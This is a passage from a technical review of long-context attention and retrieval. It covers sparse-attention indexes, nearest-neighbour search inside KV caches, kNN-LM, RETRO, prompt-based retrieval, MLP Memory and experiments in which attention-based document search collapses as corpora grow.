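These models use a nearest-neighbour lookup to choose which entries to read. Each selecting layer keeps a second, shorter key for every entry, scores these index keys against the current token and passes the few hundred or few thousand highest-scoring entries to attention. The search is exact and takes time proportional to the length of the text, but the index keys are small enough for a GPU to scan quickly. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each index key takes 132 bytes and covers four tokens, and 12 layers have their own set. The index for a million tokens is therefore about 400 MB, while the keys and values themselves take roughly 50 GB.

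Since attention reads so few entries, the keys and values can stay in main memory. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at a million tokens, Xia and colleagues found that fetching the chosen entries added 1.3 milliseconds to a 45-millisecond step. The index then takes up most of the GPU memory per request, at 63% in the Qwen model, 75% in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 90% in GLM-5.2.

The Twindex system keeps only a compressed copy of the index on the GPU. It uses the copy to pick candidates, then rescores them with the original index keys from main memory. In a test with a four-bit copy of Qwen's index, picking 512 entries directly found 84.0% of the right ones, while picking 1,280 candidates and rescoring them found 99.6%. The final system uses even smaller copies and finds 94.9%, but the entries it misses carry very little weight in the softmax. At a million tokens, it served 1.6 to 3 times as many requests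 at once, and the models' average benchmark scores fell by at most 3.1%.

### Nearest-neighbour search inside a trained model's KV cache

The models above learned to select entries during training. A model trained with full attention can also read sparsely, because most of the softmax weight often falls on a small share of the slots. In Llama-3-8B with a prompt of 100,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring slots held 89% of the weight on average. The important slots change from token to token, so the model needs a new search for each one. When the researchers reused the first generated token's top 1,000 slots for later tokens, the share fell to 71%.

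Ordinary indexes are bad at finding the keys that best match a query. To find 95% of the 100 best keys, a clustering index had to scan 30–50% of all the keys, and HNSW got stuck before it found that many. When the search used keys in place of queries, the same indexes needed to scan only 1–5%.

An attention layer computes queries and keys with different weight matrices, so they lie in different regions of the space. Queries were more than ten times as far from the keys as other keys were, by a distance measure that accounts for how the keys are spread out. An ordinary index groups keys that are close to each other, but two keys that both score highly for some query can be far apart.

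Liu and colleagues address this by building the index from the queries. During prefill, the model computes a query for every token in the prompt. Their system, RetrievalAttention, finds the exact nearest keys for each of these queries. It then links keys that score highly for the same query and discards the queries. Searching the resulting neighbour graph requires scanning only 1–3% of the keys.

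RetrievalAttention keeps the first 128 tokens and the last 512 on the GPU. The rest stay in main memory, where the CPU searches for the 100 best keys for each head. This table shows seconds per generated token for Llama-3-8B. The RTX 4090 is a consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory.

| Method | RTX 4090, 128,000 tokens | A100, 128,000 tokens | A100, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention with a KV cache | out of memory | 0.033 | out of memory |
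| Exact search | 0.922 | 0.564 | 3.69 |
| Clustering index | 0.373 | 0.345 | 1.889 |
| RetrievalAttention | 0.188 | 0.155 | 0.172 |

On the RTX 4090, RetrievalAttention was 4.9 times as fast as exact search and almost twice as fast as the clustering index. On the A100 at 128,000 tokens, where the cache fits in GPU memory, full attention was nearly five times as fast as RetrievalAttention. The index is therefore mainly useful for running the model at lengths where the cache doesn't fit. The timings leave out building the indexes, and each prompt needs 1,024 of them, one for each query head in each layer.

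In *CTkvr*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2025) built an index up to 50 times as fast as an HNSW graph and up to 1,000 times as fast as a clustering index. They noticed that nearby tokens tend to have similar queries, and that similar queries share most of their best keys. Their index therefore stores only the last queries in the prompt, up to 2,048, each with a list of its best keys. To read, the system finds the four stored queries most similar to the new one, rescores the keys on their lists and keeps the best 512 or 1,024. The new query then joins the index with its own list and replaces the oldest.

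With 96,000 tokens of context, the system generated three to four times as many tokens per second as full attention, because moving most of the cache to main memory let the GPU serve 10 to 20 times as many requests at once. Lu and colleagues' figure of less than 1% accuracy loss is right for the average over several context lengths when the system reads 1,024 keys, but the loss grows with length. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3-8B's score on a set of long-context tasks fell from 79.7% to 76.6% with 1,024 keys and to 74.8% with 512.

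ParisKV, by Qi and colleagues, uses fixed directions to keep its index accurate as the model adds new keys. It also moves the search from the CPU to the GPU. The GPU holds a four-bit summary of each key, uses the summaries to choose 100 slots and fetches only those from main memory. With a million tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, ParisKV took 49 milliseconds per token, compared with 830 for an earlier system based on hashing and 2,179 for one based on product quantisation. Between 64,000 and 256,000 tokens, where full attention could still run, ParisKV's best throughput was 2.1 to 2.8 times that of full attention, again because it could serve more requests together.

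In a test of its search alone, ParisKV found only 64% of the true top 100 keys, but it matched or beat full attention in seven of nine comparisons on long reasoning problems. The two losses, of 7 and 10 percentage points, were on a set of 30 competition maths problems, so each amounts to two or three problems. This suggests that attention can work well even when the search misses many of the nearest keys, at least on reasoning tasks.

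### How fast attention can be in theory

These systems work on trained models, but that doesn't guarantee a fast and accurate read for every input. In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song studied how fast any algorithm can approximate attention when n queries read n slots. *WILDCAT* (Schröder and Mackey, 2026) summarises the favourable half of the answer, which is that an algorithm can get very close to the exact output in time almost proportional to n if the numbers in the queries and keys are small enough.

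For vectors whose length is proportional to log n, the dividing line is an entry size of about √(log n). At that size, no algorithm can run in substantially less than n² time, unless a widely believed conjecture about how long it takes to solve logic puzzles is false.

Alman and Song divide each dot product by the dimension of the vectors, so entries of about √(log n) give scores of about log n, which is roughly the margin a softmax needs to put much of its weight on one slot. Their fast algorithm works in a range where scores are too small for a head to single out a slot in a large memory. The read is then a broad average, which is much easier to summarise than a read concentrated on one slot.

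The lower bound applies to worst-case inputs, so some inputs can be easier. Schröder and Mackey's method chooses a small subset of the keys and reweights them to stand in for the others. They show that it can stay fast and accurate for some inputs with larger entries or longer vectors than Alman and Song's algorithm allows.

Another option is to change what attention computes. *Fast attention mechanisms* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines Approximate Nearest Neighbor Attention, in which each query averages only the values of nearby keys. Every key within a distance r of the query must get some weight, and no key further away than c × r may get any. Keys in between may or may not get weight, and this freedom makes the read fast.

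One algorithm uses locality-sensitive hashing without scoring any keys. Each bucket stores the sum and count of its values. A read adds the sums from the query's matching buckets, one per hash table, and divides by their total count. If one matching bucket holds the values 10 and 20 and another holds only the 10, the read returns 40 / 3, or about 13.3.

With the best known hashing, the time for n queries grows roughly as n to the power 1 + 1/c², but the wrong keys must be at least c times as far from the query as the right ones, or they can end up in the average. For a million tokens and c = 2, hashing takes about 32 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring smaller factors.

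This restricted form of attention can still compute a great deal. In a standard model of parallel computing, many machines with small memories alternate between working alone and exchanging messages. Any algorithm that takes R rounds of messages in this model has an equivalent transformer with restricted attention and a number of layers proportional to R, the same guarantee that earlier work gave for ordinary transformers. Sorting, for example, takes a fixed number of rounds, and finding the connected parts of a graph takes about log n. Restricted attention can also reproduce any transformer that uses low-rank attention, which replaces the full table of weights with a product of two smaller ones.

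These proofs allow each layer to apply any function to a token, so they show what such a network can represent, not what training would find. The researchers did train small networks that approximately solved two of the tasks, including one that follows a chain of references through a text.

### Choosing a read for 10,000, a million and a billion tokens

The table applies the sizes above to three memories, again with Llama-3-8B and 100-token passages.

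| | 10,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | 1.3 GB | 131 GB | 131 TB |
| KV cache at 890 bytes per token | 8.9 MB | 890 MB | 890 GB |
| Passage vectors | 0.4 MB | 41 MB | 41 GB |
| Multiplications to read the context, per generated token | 2.6 billion | 262 billion | 262 trillion |
| Multiplications for an exact passage search, per question | 0.1 million | 10 million | 10 billion |

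For 10,000 tokens, full attention is the better choice. Reading the context adds only about a third to the 8 billion multiplications that the model's weights need for each token. On an RTX 4090, Liu and colleagues measured prefill times of 1.2 seconds for 8,000 tokens and 2.7 seconds for 16,000, so 10,000 tokens should take under two seconds. A lookup could save part of that time but might leave out the passage that matters.

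For a million tokens, an ordinary KV cache no longer fits on one A100, so the choice is between retrieval and sparse attention. It depends on the questions:

- If each answer depends on a few passages, and the text changes often or gets only a few questions, retrieval is much cheaper. It takes about a seventeenth of the arithmetic for a single question.
- If a long session keeps returning to the same text, or answers draw on many parts of it, a model trained with sparse attention is a better fit. Its cache takes under 1 GB, and the operator can save it between questions.
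- If the operator has to use an existing model that was trained with full attention, searching its KV cache makes long contexts possible on a GPU that couldn't otherwise hold them.

How reliably attention finds the right passage among a million tokens is a separate question, and it can overrule the cost.

For a billion tokens, only the passage index is practical. If attention time keeps growing with the square of the length, the prefill would take one A100 more than 50 years. Even at 890 bytes per token, the cache would be 890 GB. The text would also be a thousand times as long as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accepts. The A100 could encode the same text as passages in about 19 hours, and the 41 GB of vectors would fit in its memory.

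An exact search over those 10 million vectors takes only slightly more arithmetic than applying the model's weights to generate one token of the answer. An approximate index is therefore worthwhile mainly when many users search at once or when the vectors have to stay in slower memory. If the search returns the best 100 passages, the language model has 10,000 tokens to read, which is few enough for full attention.

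## Retrieval-augmented language models and what a large store adds

A retrieval-augmented language model receives passages found by searching an external index. It uses both kinds of read: nearest-neighbour lookup picks a few slots from the index, and a softmax then weights what the lookup returned. The main designs differ in where the retrieved material enters the network, which determines how much of the network can process it.

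| Design | One slot holds | The model searches | Retrieved material enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM (2019) | A context vector and the token that came next | For every token | The output probabilities |
| RETRO (2021) | 64 tokens of text and the 64 after them | Every 64 tokens | Extra attention layers |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (2020) | A passage of about 100 words | Usually once per question | The prompt |

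### kNN-LM: neighbours vote on the next token

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) attached a store to a trained language model without changing its weights. The model reads a collection of text once and, at each position, saves the vector entering the last layer's feed-forward network as a key and the token that follows in the text as its value. For WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the store had 103 million slots.

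To predict a token, the model computes the same kind of vector for the text so far and finds the 1,024 nearest keys. Each neighbour votes for its stored token, with a weight that falls as the squared distance dᵢ grows. The probability of token y is

p_kNN(y) = Σ exp(−dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

where the upper sum covers only the neighbours whose value is y and the lower sum covers all of them. This is a top-k softmax with −dᵢ as the score. Averaging the values makes sense here because the result is a set of probabilities for the next token.

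Suppose the text so far ends with "Bizet's", and the lookup returns "Carmen" at distance 1, "opera" at distance 2 and "Carmen" again at distance 2. The three weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.135 before scaling, so "Carmen" gets 79% of the total weight and "opera" gets 21%.

The model then mixes the vote with its own prediction:

p(y) = λ p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y)

The weight λ is the same for every token, and Khandelwal and colleagues chose it on held-out text. The best value on WikiText-103 was 0.25. In a test sentence about a singer's role in Bizet's opera, the nearest-neighbour vote gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.624 and the model alone gave it 0.167, so the mixture with λ = 0.25 gives it 0.28.

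The table shows perplexity on test text. The two book results come from the same test text, so they are comparable. The two Wikipedia results are not, because they come from different test texts that were split into tokens differently.

| Model trained on | Store built from | Tested on | Without store | With store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | The same text | Wikipedia | 18.65 | 16.12 |
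| Books | The same text | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

In the third row, searching the 3 billion tokens helped more than training on them, since a model of the same size trained on all of them reached 15.17. That model was trained for only twice as many steps on 30 times as much text, so a larger model or a longer run might have reversed the result.

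In the last row, adding a store from another domain, books, cut the Wikipedia model's perplexity by 14 points without any retraining. The best λ rose to 0.65, so the mixture relied mostly on the lookup. A model trained on books still did far better, with a perplexity of 11.89.

### Why searching the training text helps

The first two rows are surprising because the store held nothing that the model hadn't already seen in training. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that a language model is better at recognising similar contexts than at predicting what follows them. The vote uses the model's ability to recognise similar contexts to make up for its weaker predictions.

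*Generalization through Memorization: Nearest Neighbor Language Models* tests whether memorising the training text in the weights helps as much as looking it up in an external store. The same network was trained without dropout, a technique that discourages memorisation, until it predicted every training token perfectly. Mixing this network with the original lowered perplexity on held-out text by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store. Mixing in a model based on counts of short word sequences lowered it by 0.2, so matching exact wording wasn't enough either.

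Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found that much of the benefit of nearest-neighbour lookup doesn't need a store. Their language model had 268 million parameters, and its store of nearly 150 million slots took up about 300 GB. They replaced the store with a small table of trainable vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. Like the lookup, the table used the model's vector from before the last feed-forward network. Perplexity fell from 21.75 to 20.35 with the table and to 19.10 with the store. Just over half of the gain therefore came from combining predictions based on two different vectors.

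Approximate search also did better than exact search, with a perplexity of 19.17 compared with 19.74. Part of the difference came from the temperature, which needed separate tuning for each kind of search, but approximate search kept a small advantage after tuning. Xu and colleagues suggest that the errors in approximate search act as regularisation. The store comes from the model's own training text, and exact search may fit that text too closely.

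Perplexity fell almost steadily as the store grew from 5% of its slots to all of them. Giving each token in the small trained table several vectors instead of one didn't close the gap with the store, so the store provided something that table couldn't.

### A better average with no better answers

Perplexity averages the loss, −log p, over the tokens, so a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. With λ = 0.25, a correct token that no neighbour votes for loses a quarter of its probability, which adds 0.29 to its loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.001 and every neighbour votes for it, the probability rises to 0.25 and the loss falls by 5.5, enough to offset 19 tokens that got no votes.

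Misses are common because the vote is so concentrated. *Memory Decoder* (2025) reports that the vote typically gives nonzero probability to only two or three of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, measured the effect of adding a store of 117 million slots to a small GPT-2 model. Average perplexity fell from 14.8 to 12.6, but the store raised the probability of only 42% of the correct tokens and lowered it for the rest.

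They then had the model continue 5,000 passages with and without the store. The store made the text slightly more like human writing by one automatic measure, but worse by another, the perplexity that a GPT-3 model assigned to it. Three English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the plain model's version 51% of the time. A comparison this small could easily miss a modest difference, but it showed no sign of an improvement as large as the one in the model's own perplexity. A different model, trained together with its lookup, did no better.

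Generating text also gives the lookup harder queries. In a perplexity test, the query always comes from human writing, like the text in the store. In generation, it comes from the model's own words, including its mistakes. Wang, Song and colleagues found that as the generated text grew longer, the uncertainty of the vote rose faster than that of the model's own predictions.

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested kNN-LM on 22 datasets with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One store held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and another held 200 million tokens from maths textbooks. The stores gave some small gains in classifying texts by sentiment or topic. The maths store raised one model's accuracy on film reviews from 79.7% to 82.6%, even though the retrieved contexts had nothing to do with the films.

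The stores mostly lowered scores slightly on tasks that need reasoning. The paper's text describes a three-point drop on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but its results show changes of between −0.7 and +0.4 points with the Wikipedia store. The largest drop was on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, where Llama 2 fell from 41.8% to 38.3% with the Wikipedia store.

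Geng and colleagues also tested whether poor search was the cause. They built stores from the questions and answers themselves, including the test questions, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours.

| Questions | Perplexity without store | Perplexity with store | Correct without store | Correct with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (multiple choice) | 255.8 | 9.4 | 55.8% | 95.6% |
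| Natural Questions | 112.6 | 8.9 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| HotpotQA | 158.3 | 8.2 | 25.1% | 49.9% |

Better search would clearly help, but the model still answered more than half of the open questions wrongly when it had the right answer available. Perplexity improves whenever the correct token becomes more likely, but a correct answer usually requires that token to be the most likely. Suppose the store raises the probability of the right name from 0.01 to 0.10 and that of a wrong name from 0.02 to 0.30. Perplexity on that token falls from 100 to 10, but the model still gives the wrong name.

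Questions that combine facts often produce this pattern. One HotpotQA question asks which actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The model alone correctly answered Don S. Davis. With the store, it retrieved contexts that listed the *Stargate SG-1* cast and answered Michael Shanks. Each neighbour votes separately, and the mixture only adds up the votes. The retrieved text never passes through a layer that could check which name meets both conditions.

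Changing λ, the weight of the vote, didn't solve this. When Geng and colleagues tuned it directly on HotpotQA and OpenBookQA examples with the Wikipedia store, the best value was close to zero. They note that larger stores or models might give different results.

### RETRO: attention layers that read the neighbours

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduces RETRO, a model in which the network itself reads the text the lookup finds. RETRO splits its text into chunks of 64 tokens. Each slot's key is the average of the vectors that BERT, an older text encoder, gives to one chunk, and its value is that chunk's text plus the next 64 tokens of the same document.

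After each chunk of its own text, RETRO looks up the most similar chunks in the store and uses them to predict the next chunk. A small encoder turns the neighbours' text into vectors. One in every three layers of the main network then reads these vectors through cross-attention, with queries from the model's own text and keys and values from the neighbours. With two neighbours of 128 tokens each, the softmax covers 256 vectors, while the lookup that chose the neighbours searched billions of chunks.

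Storing chunks instead of single tokens made this scale possible. Borgeaud and colleagues calculated that kNN-LM would need 15 TB of keys for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, compared with 215 GB for RETRO. They trained with a store of 600 billion tokens and tested with one of 1.75 trillion, which took up 93 TB. Each search of the larger store took 10 milliseconds and covered 64 tokens. Because BERT stayed frozen, they could find the neighbours of all the training text in advance, without the index refreshes that REALM needed.

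On the Pile, a collection of many kinds of text, RETRO (7.5 billion parameters) predicted most of the test sets better than two larger models without retrieval, Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion). On maths problems and a technical chat forum, it did no better than an ordinary transformer of about its own size, probably because the retrieved neighbours didn't help there.

Some of the gain came from test text that was also in the store. On WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 22.96 to 3.92 with the full store, too large a drop to come from better prediction alone. Borgeaud and colleagues also scored only the chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their nearest match in the training data. RETRO still beat the ordinary transformer on these, so copying didn't explain all of the gain.

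RETRO, which reads the retrieved neighbours in extra layers, reached a perplexity of 18.97 on WikiText-103. This was only slightly better than the 19.54 reached by the researchers' own version of kNN-LM when both searched Wikipedia. The extra layers were more useful for answering questions. After fine-tuning, RETRO answered 45.5% of Natural Questions correctly using 20 retrieved passages, while an ordinary transformer of similar size got 30.4% without them.

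Developers can also add RETRO's layers to an existing model. Training only the new layers, which hold less than 10% of the weights, on 3% of the usual amount of text gave nearly the same perplexity as training RETRO from scratch.

### Retrieval in the prompt

kNN-LM and RETRO are now mostly of historical interest. Most retrieval systems in 2025 and 2026 put the retrieved text in the prompt, where the transformer reads it with the same attention layers as the question. The standard pipeline has four steps:

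1. Split the documents into passages, encode each one as a vector and build an index.
2. Encode the question and look up the most similar passages.
3. If needed, rescore those passages with a slower, more accurate model and keep the best few.
4. Place the passages in the prompt with the question and let the model write an answer.

*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) treats joining retrieved and learned knowledge as a separate problem, alongside retrieval and generation. In the original system, Lewis and colleagues had the generator read the question with one passage at a time, then averaged the resulting probabilities, weighted by a top-k softmax over the retriever's scores, as in REALM. One version averaged the probabilities of whole answers. The other averaged at every token, so it could draw on several passages in one sentence. When it wrote a quiz clue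 for Hemingway, it relied on one document for *The Sun Also Rises* and another for *A Farewell to Arms*. Neither version let the network compare passages directly, which modern systems allow by putting all the passages in one prompt.

The version that averaged whole answers got 44.5% of Natural Questions right with a 400-million-parameter generator, compared with 34.5% for T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model without retrieval. The system also drew on what the generator had learned in training, since it answered 11.8% of the questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

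Convenience probably explains much of the success of putting retrieved text in the prompt. This method needs no new layers, doesn't require a search at every token, and works with any language model, including one whose weights are private. The operator can change the documents without retraining the model, or change the model and keep the same documents.

Newer systems mostly change when and how the model searches. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026) cites several kinds. Corrective systems check whether the retrieved passages are relevant and search again if they aren't. Adaptive systems choose how much to search based on the question's complexity. Agentic systems let the model write its own search queries, read the results and decide what to look for next.

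Repeated search suits questions that combine facts. For the question about the two television series, a model can look up the cast of *Stargate SG-1*, then search for each name with *Twin Peaks*. The hops in End-to-End Memory Networks work similarly, with the result of one read shaping the next query, but here the model writes each query in words.

Researchers are also still building lookups into the network, but few of these lookups search an outside collection of text. In Zhoubian and colleagues' table of memory designs, the explicit memories from 2025 and 2026 are mainly learned slots, hashed tables and weights that keep changing while the model runs. Their survey leaves out systems that work through the prompt. The latest long-context models use sparse attention, which also relies on nearest-neighbour lookup but searches the model's own KV cache. Some researchers skip the lookup and put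 a whole collection of documents in the context.

### MLP Memory: a network that imitates the lookup

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, tested whether a model still needs the store once a network has learned to imitate it. They built a kNN-LM store from 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and recorded the neighbours' vote for each position in the text, leaving out the position's own slot. They then trained a separate network of 1 billion parameters to predict the vote from the language model's vector. At run time, the network's output replaces the vote in the kNN-LM formula.

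The network was also trained to predict the actual next token. This goal had a weight of 0.6 in the loss, and matching the vote had 0.4. In tests with smaller models, combining the two goals worked better than using either alone.

The table shows average scores over five sets of questions, in per cent.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| Five retrieved documents in the prompt | 32.9 | 33.4 |
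| kNN-LM | 33.2 | 32.6 |
| MLP Memory | 35.4 | 36.1 |

The network did better than the lookup it had learned from, took up 4 GB instead of 40 TB, and produced its first token 5.6 times as fast as kNN-LM. This fits with Xu and colleagues' finding that much of kNN-LM's gain comes from a second prediction, which a trained network can supply without a search.

The comparison with retrieval in the prompt is less convincing. Adding documents lowered Llama 2's score on Natural Questions from 23.2% to 14.6%, whereas RETRO and the system of Lewis and colleagues answered the same kind of question much better with retrieved passages. Those systems had been trained to use passages, and Wei and colleagues' base models had not. Retrieval in the prompt still did clearly better on some datasets, such as HotpotQA, where Mistral scored 29.8% with documents in the prompt and 24.1% with MLP Memory.

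The results suggest that when the collection of text is fixed, a network can improve average prediction without a store at run time. Building the network still required the full store, a search for every position, and then as much computation as one training pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over the text. Whenever the text changed, the network would need the same work again, or at least further training. An operator also can't look up which document an answer came from or delete one document from the network's weights.

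### New facts, new domains and rare contexts

A store is most useful when its text is new to the model. Borgeaud and colleagues tested RETRO on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited in September 2021, months after they had collected their data. RETRO predicted these articles better than an ordinary transformer at every model size, so its older store also helped with new text. When facts have changed since training, though, the operator has to update the store, which takes far less computation than retraining the model.

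The store also has to match the domain of the text. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the Wikipedia store lowered Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.63 to 9.74 but raised it on maths textbooks from 7.90 to 8.75. The maths store lowered perplexity on the textbooks to 7.23 but raised it on Wikipedia to 11.33. Using a single λ for every token makes this worse, because the neighbours get the same weight even when they are irrelevant. A transformer that reads passages in its prompt can at least learn to give irrelevant ones little weight.

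Khandelwal and colleagues found that kNN-LM helped most with names, facts and sentences that nearly repeated the training text. According to *kNNProxy* (2026), later work found that the gains were concentrated on common tokens, with little benefit for rare ones. Both findings can be true, because a common token can follow a rare context. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, a passage about a 19th-century New Zealand rugby tour ends with "a significant impact on the", and the next word is the common word "development". The model alone gave that word a probability of 0.124. The store held a sentence about the same team with the same ending, and the vote gave "development" 0.998. A rare token, by contrast, has few slots in any store, so the lookup has few chances to find it.

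A store doesn't give a model new skills. A lookup can find text in which a number comes next, for example, but the model still has to do the counting. Geng and colleagues asked a model how many musical instruments someone has with three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The model alone correctly answered 11. With the maths store, it answered 10, because the nearest contexts were unrelated sentences that also ended just before a number.

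## Attention and nearest-neighbour retrieval tested on the same documents

A model with a long enough context could take in the whole collection and find the right document by attention alone, without a lookup to choose passages. Gollapudi and colleagues compared the two methods directly by building an attention-based searcher and a dense retriever from the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and training both on the same data.

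### How the attention model searches

The attention model is called BlockSearch. Each document in its context carries a random four-digit code, such as 7421, and the model answers each question by writing the code of the document that best fits the question. A document's tokens attend only to earlier tokens in the same document, so the model can process each document separately and reuse the keys and values for every question. The question's tokens attend to all the documents. With 10,000 documents, each head takes a softmax over about 950,000 slots.

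The researchers paired each training question with one correct document and 15 similar but wrong ones. They pooled the documents of 16 questions, so the model always had 256 to choose from. The codes changed at every training step, which kept the model from linking a code to a position in the context.

In use, the model writes its second digit after its own first digit, which may be wrong. Training only on correct codes would not cover that case, so the researchers also had the model write its own code, then trained each digit towards the codes of relevant documents that began with the same digits. Without these measures, and with the documents numbered in order, BlockSearch found almost nothing in a corpus of 5,000 documents.

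The dense retriever ranks the same documents by cosine similarity.

### Corpora from 500 to 10,000 documents

The tests used 400 questions from each of three public collections: MS MARCO (web search questions), HotpotQA and Natural Questions. For MS MARCO, each question contributed its correct document and 24 close distractors picked by a much larger retriever, giving a corpus of 10,000 documents. The smaller corpora kept all 400 correct documents and a random sample of the distractors.

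The test therefore gets harder in two ways as the corpus grows. A corpus of 500 documents contains, on average, about 0.25 of a question's 24 distractors. A corpus of 2,500 contains about 5, and one of 10,000 contains all of them. Some distractors probably answer the question too, because MS MARCO's labels miss some relevant passages, and this would lower every system's score.

The table shows recall@1 on MS MARCO as a percentage. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, without any training for this task.

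| System | 500 documents | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
| BlockSearch | 95.8 | 75.2 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 16.2 |

BlockSearch matches the dense retriever on up to 1,000 documents, four times as many as it was trained on. With 10,000 documents, it identifies the right one for one question out of 400. The contrast is clearer on HotpotQA because its distractors are easier to reject. With 10,000 documents, the dense retriever still scores 79.5% there, while BlockSearch scores 0.5%.

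Most of Gemini's fall from 95.0% to 16.2% probably comes from the test getting harder, since Gemini stays within about 4 points of the dense retriever at every size. Gollapudi and colleagues instead take the fall as evidence that the collapse isn't specific to their model. Only BlockSearch drops to zero. A smaller model trained in the same way, SmolLM2-360M, drops even sooner, to 1% or less at 5,000 documents on all three collections.

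### What happens inside one layer

To find out why BlockSearch fails, the researchers looked at layer 19 of 28, just as the model starts to write the code. A layer's output is a sum over all the tokens it reads, so they could split it into the part from the right document and the part from everything else. The second column below gives the length of the right document's part divided by the length of the whole output. The last two columns describe the six heads in this layer that do most of the searching.

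| Documents | Right document's share of the output | Attention weight on the right document | Right document's highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.823 | 25.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.478 | 24.7 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 0.102 | 23.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.018 | 19.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 13.9 |

The output shrinks by only 36%, so the layer still passes on a strong signal, but that signal now comes mostly from the wrong documents. The output also depends less on the question, as the typical cosine similarity between outputs for two different questions rises from 0.47 to 0.90.

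Attention dilution explains part of this. Having 20 times as many documents would by itself cut the odds of attending to the right one by a factor of 20, but the odds fell by a factor of about 2,800. The remaining factor of about 140 comes from the right document's score falling relative to the others.

That fall is surprising because BlockSearch processes each document separately, so a document's keys barely depend on the rest of the corpus. The query must have changed, probably because earlier layers had already read too much from the wrong documents. Dilution in one layer would then worsen the search in the next.

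Some heads still found the right document when the model as a whole did not. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads gave the right document its highest score for 33% of the questions, but the model named it for only 18.8%. With 10,000 documents, the figure for the heads fell to 8%, so better use of their scores couldn't have made the model accurate at that size.

### A sink, a sharper softmax and a shortlist

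Gollapudi and colleagues tried three changes to the attention. The first adds a learned constant to the softmax's denominator. This works like an extra, empty slot, called a sink, which absorbs weight when a head finds no good match:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) + exp(b))

The second is Nakanishi's log-scaled softmax, which multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the memory's size.

The third, routing, is a top-k softmax over whole documents. At layer 16, each head scores each document by its best-matching token, and the model sums these scores across heads. Only the 256 highest-scoring documents take part in attention from layer 17 onwards.

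This table gives recall@1 at the largest corpus sizes, which are 10,000 documents for MS MARCO and HotpotQA and about 8,600 for Natural Questions.

| System | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |
| BlockSearch | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| With a sink | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| With log-scaled softmax | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| With routing | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
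| With log scaling and routing | 20.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |

The sink hardly helps because it multiplies every document's weight by the same factor. The layer's output gets smaller, but the right document's share of it stays the same. With 10,000 documents, log scaling raises the right document's weight in layer 19 from 0.002 to 0.019, which is enough to recover much of the loss.

Routing works best overall. It shortlists 256 documents, the same number the model trained on, so the later layers never process a larger memory than they did in training. The shortlist contained the right document for 96% of the MS MARCO questions, but the model ranked that document first for only 18.8% of them and in its top five for 47.5%. Most errors therefore come from choosing among close candidates, which the dense retriever does about as poorly.

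With 400 questions, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the MS MARCO scores for log scaling, routing, their combination and the dense retriever are too close to rank with any confidence. On HotpotQA, the 22-point gap between log scaling and routing is far too large to be chance.

With 10,000 documents, routing also cut the time per question from 4.5 seconds to 0.84 seconds on eight A100 GPUs. The model still needed a KV cache of about 101 GiB, compared with 20 MB for the dense retriever's vectors.

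### Tests unlike the training data

Attention beat nearest-neighbour retrieval most clearly on LIMIT, the dataset about made-up people and the things they like. Neither model had trained on anything similar. The researchers counted an answer as correct if either of a question's two right documents came first.

| System | 46 documents | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 17.6 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
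| BlockSearch | 35.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| With log scaling | 50.1 | 19.6 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| With log scaling and routing | 50.1 | 28.1 | 20.2 | 13.5 |

The dense retriever has to fit a person's whole list of likes into one vector before it sees the question, while attention can compare the question with every word on the list. Still, 13.5% is a poor score on this task, far below what plain word matching achieved on the full set of 50,000 documents.

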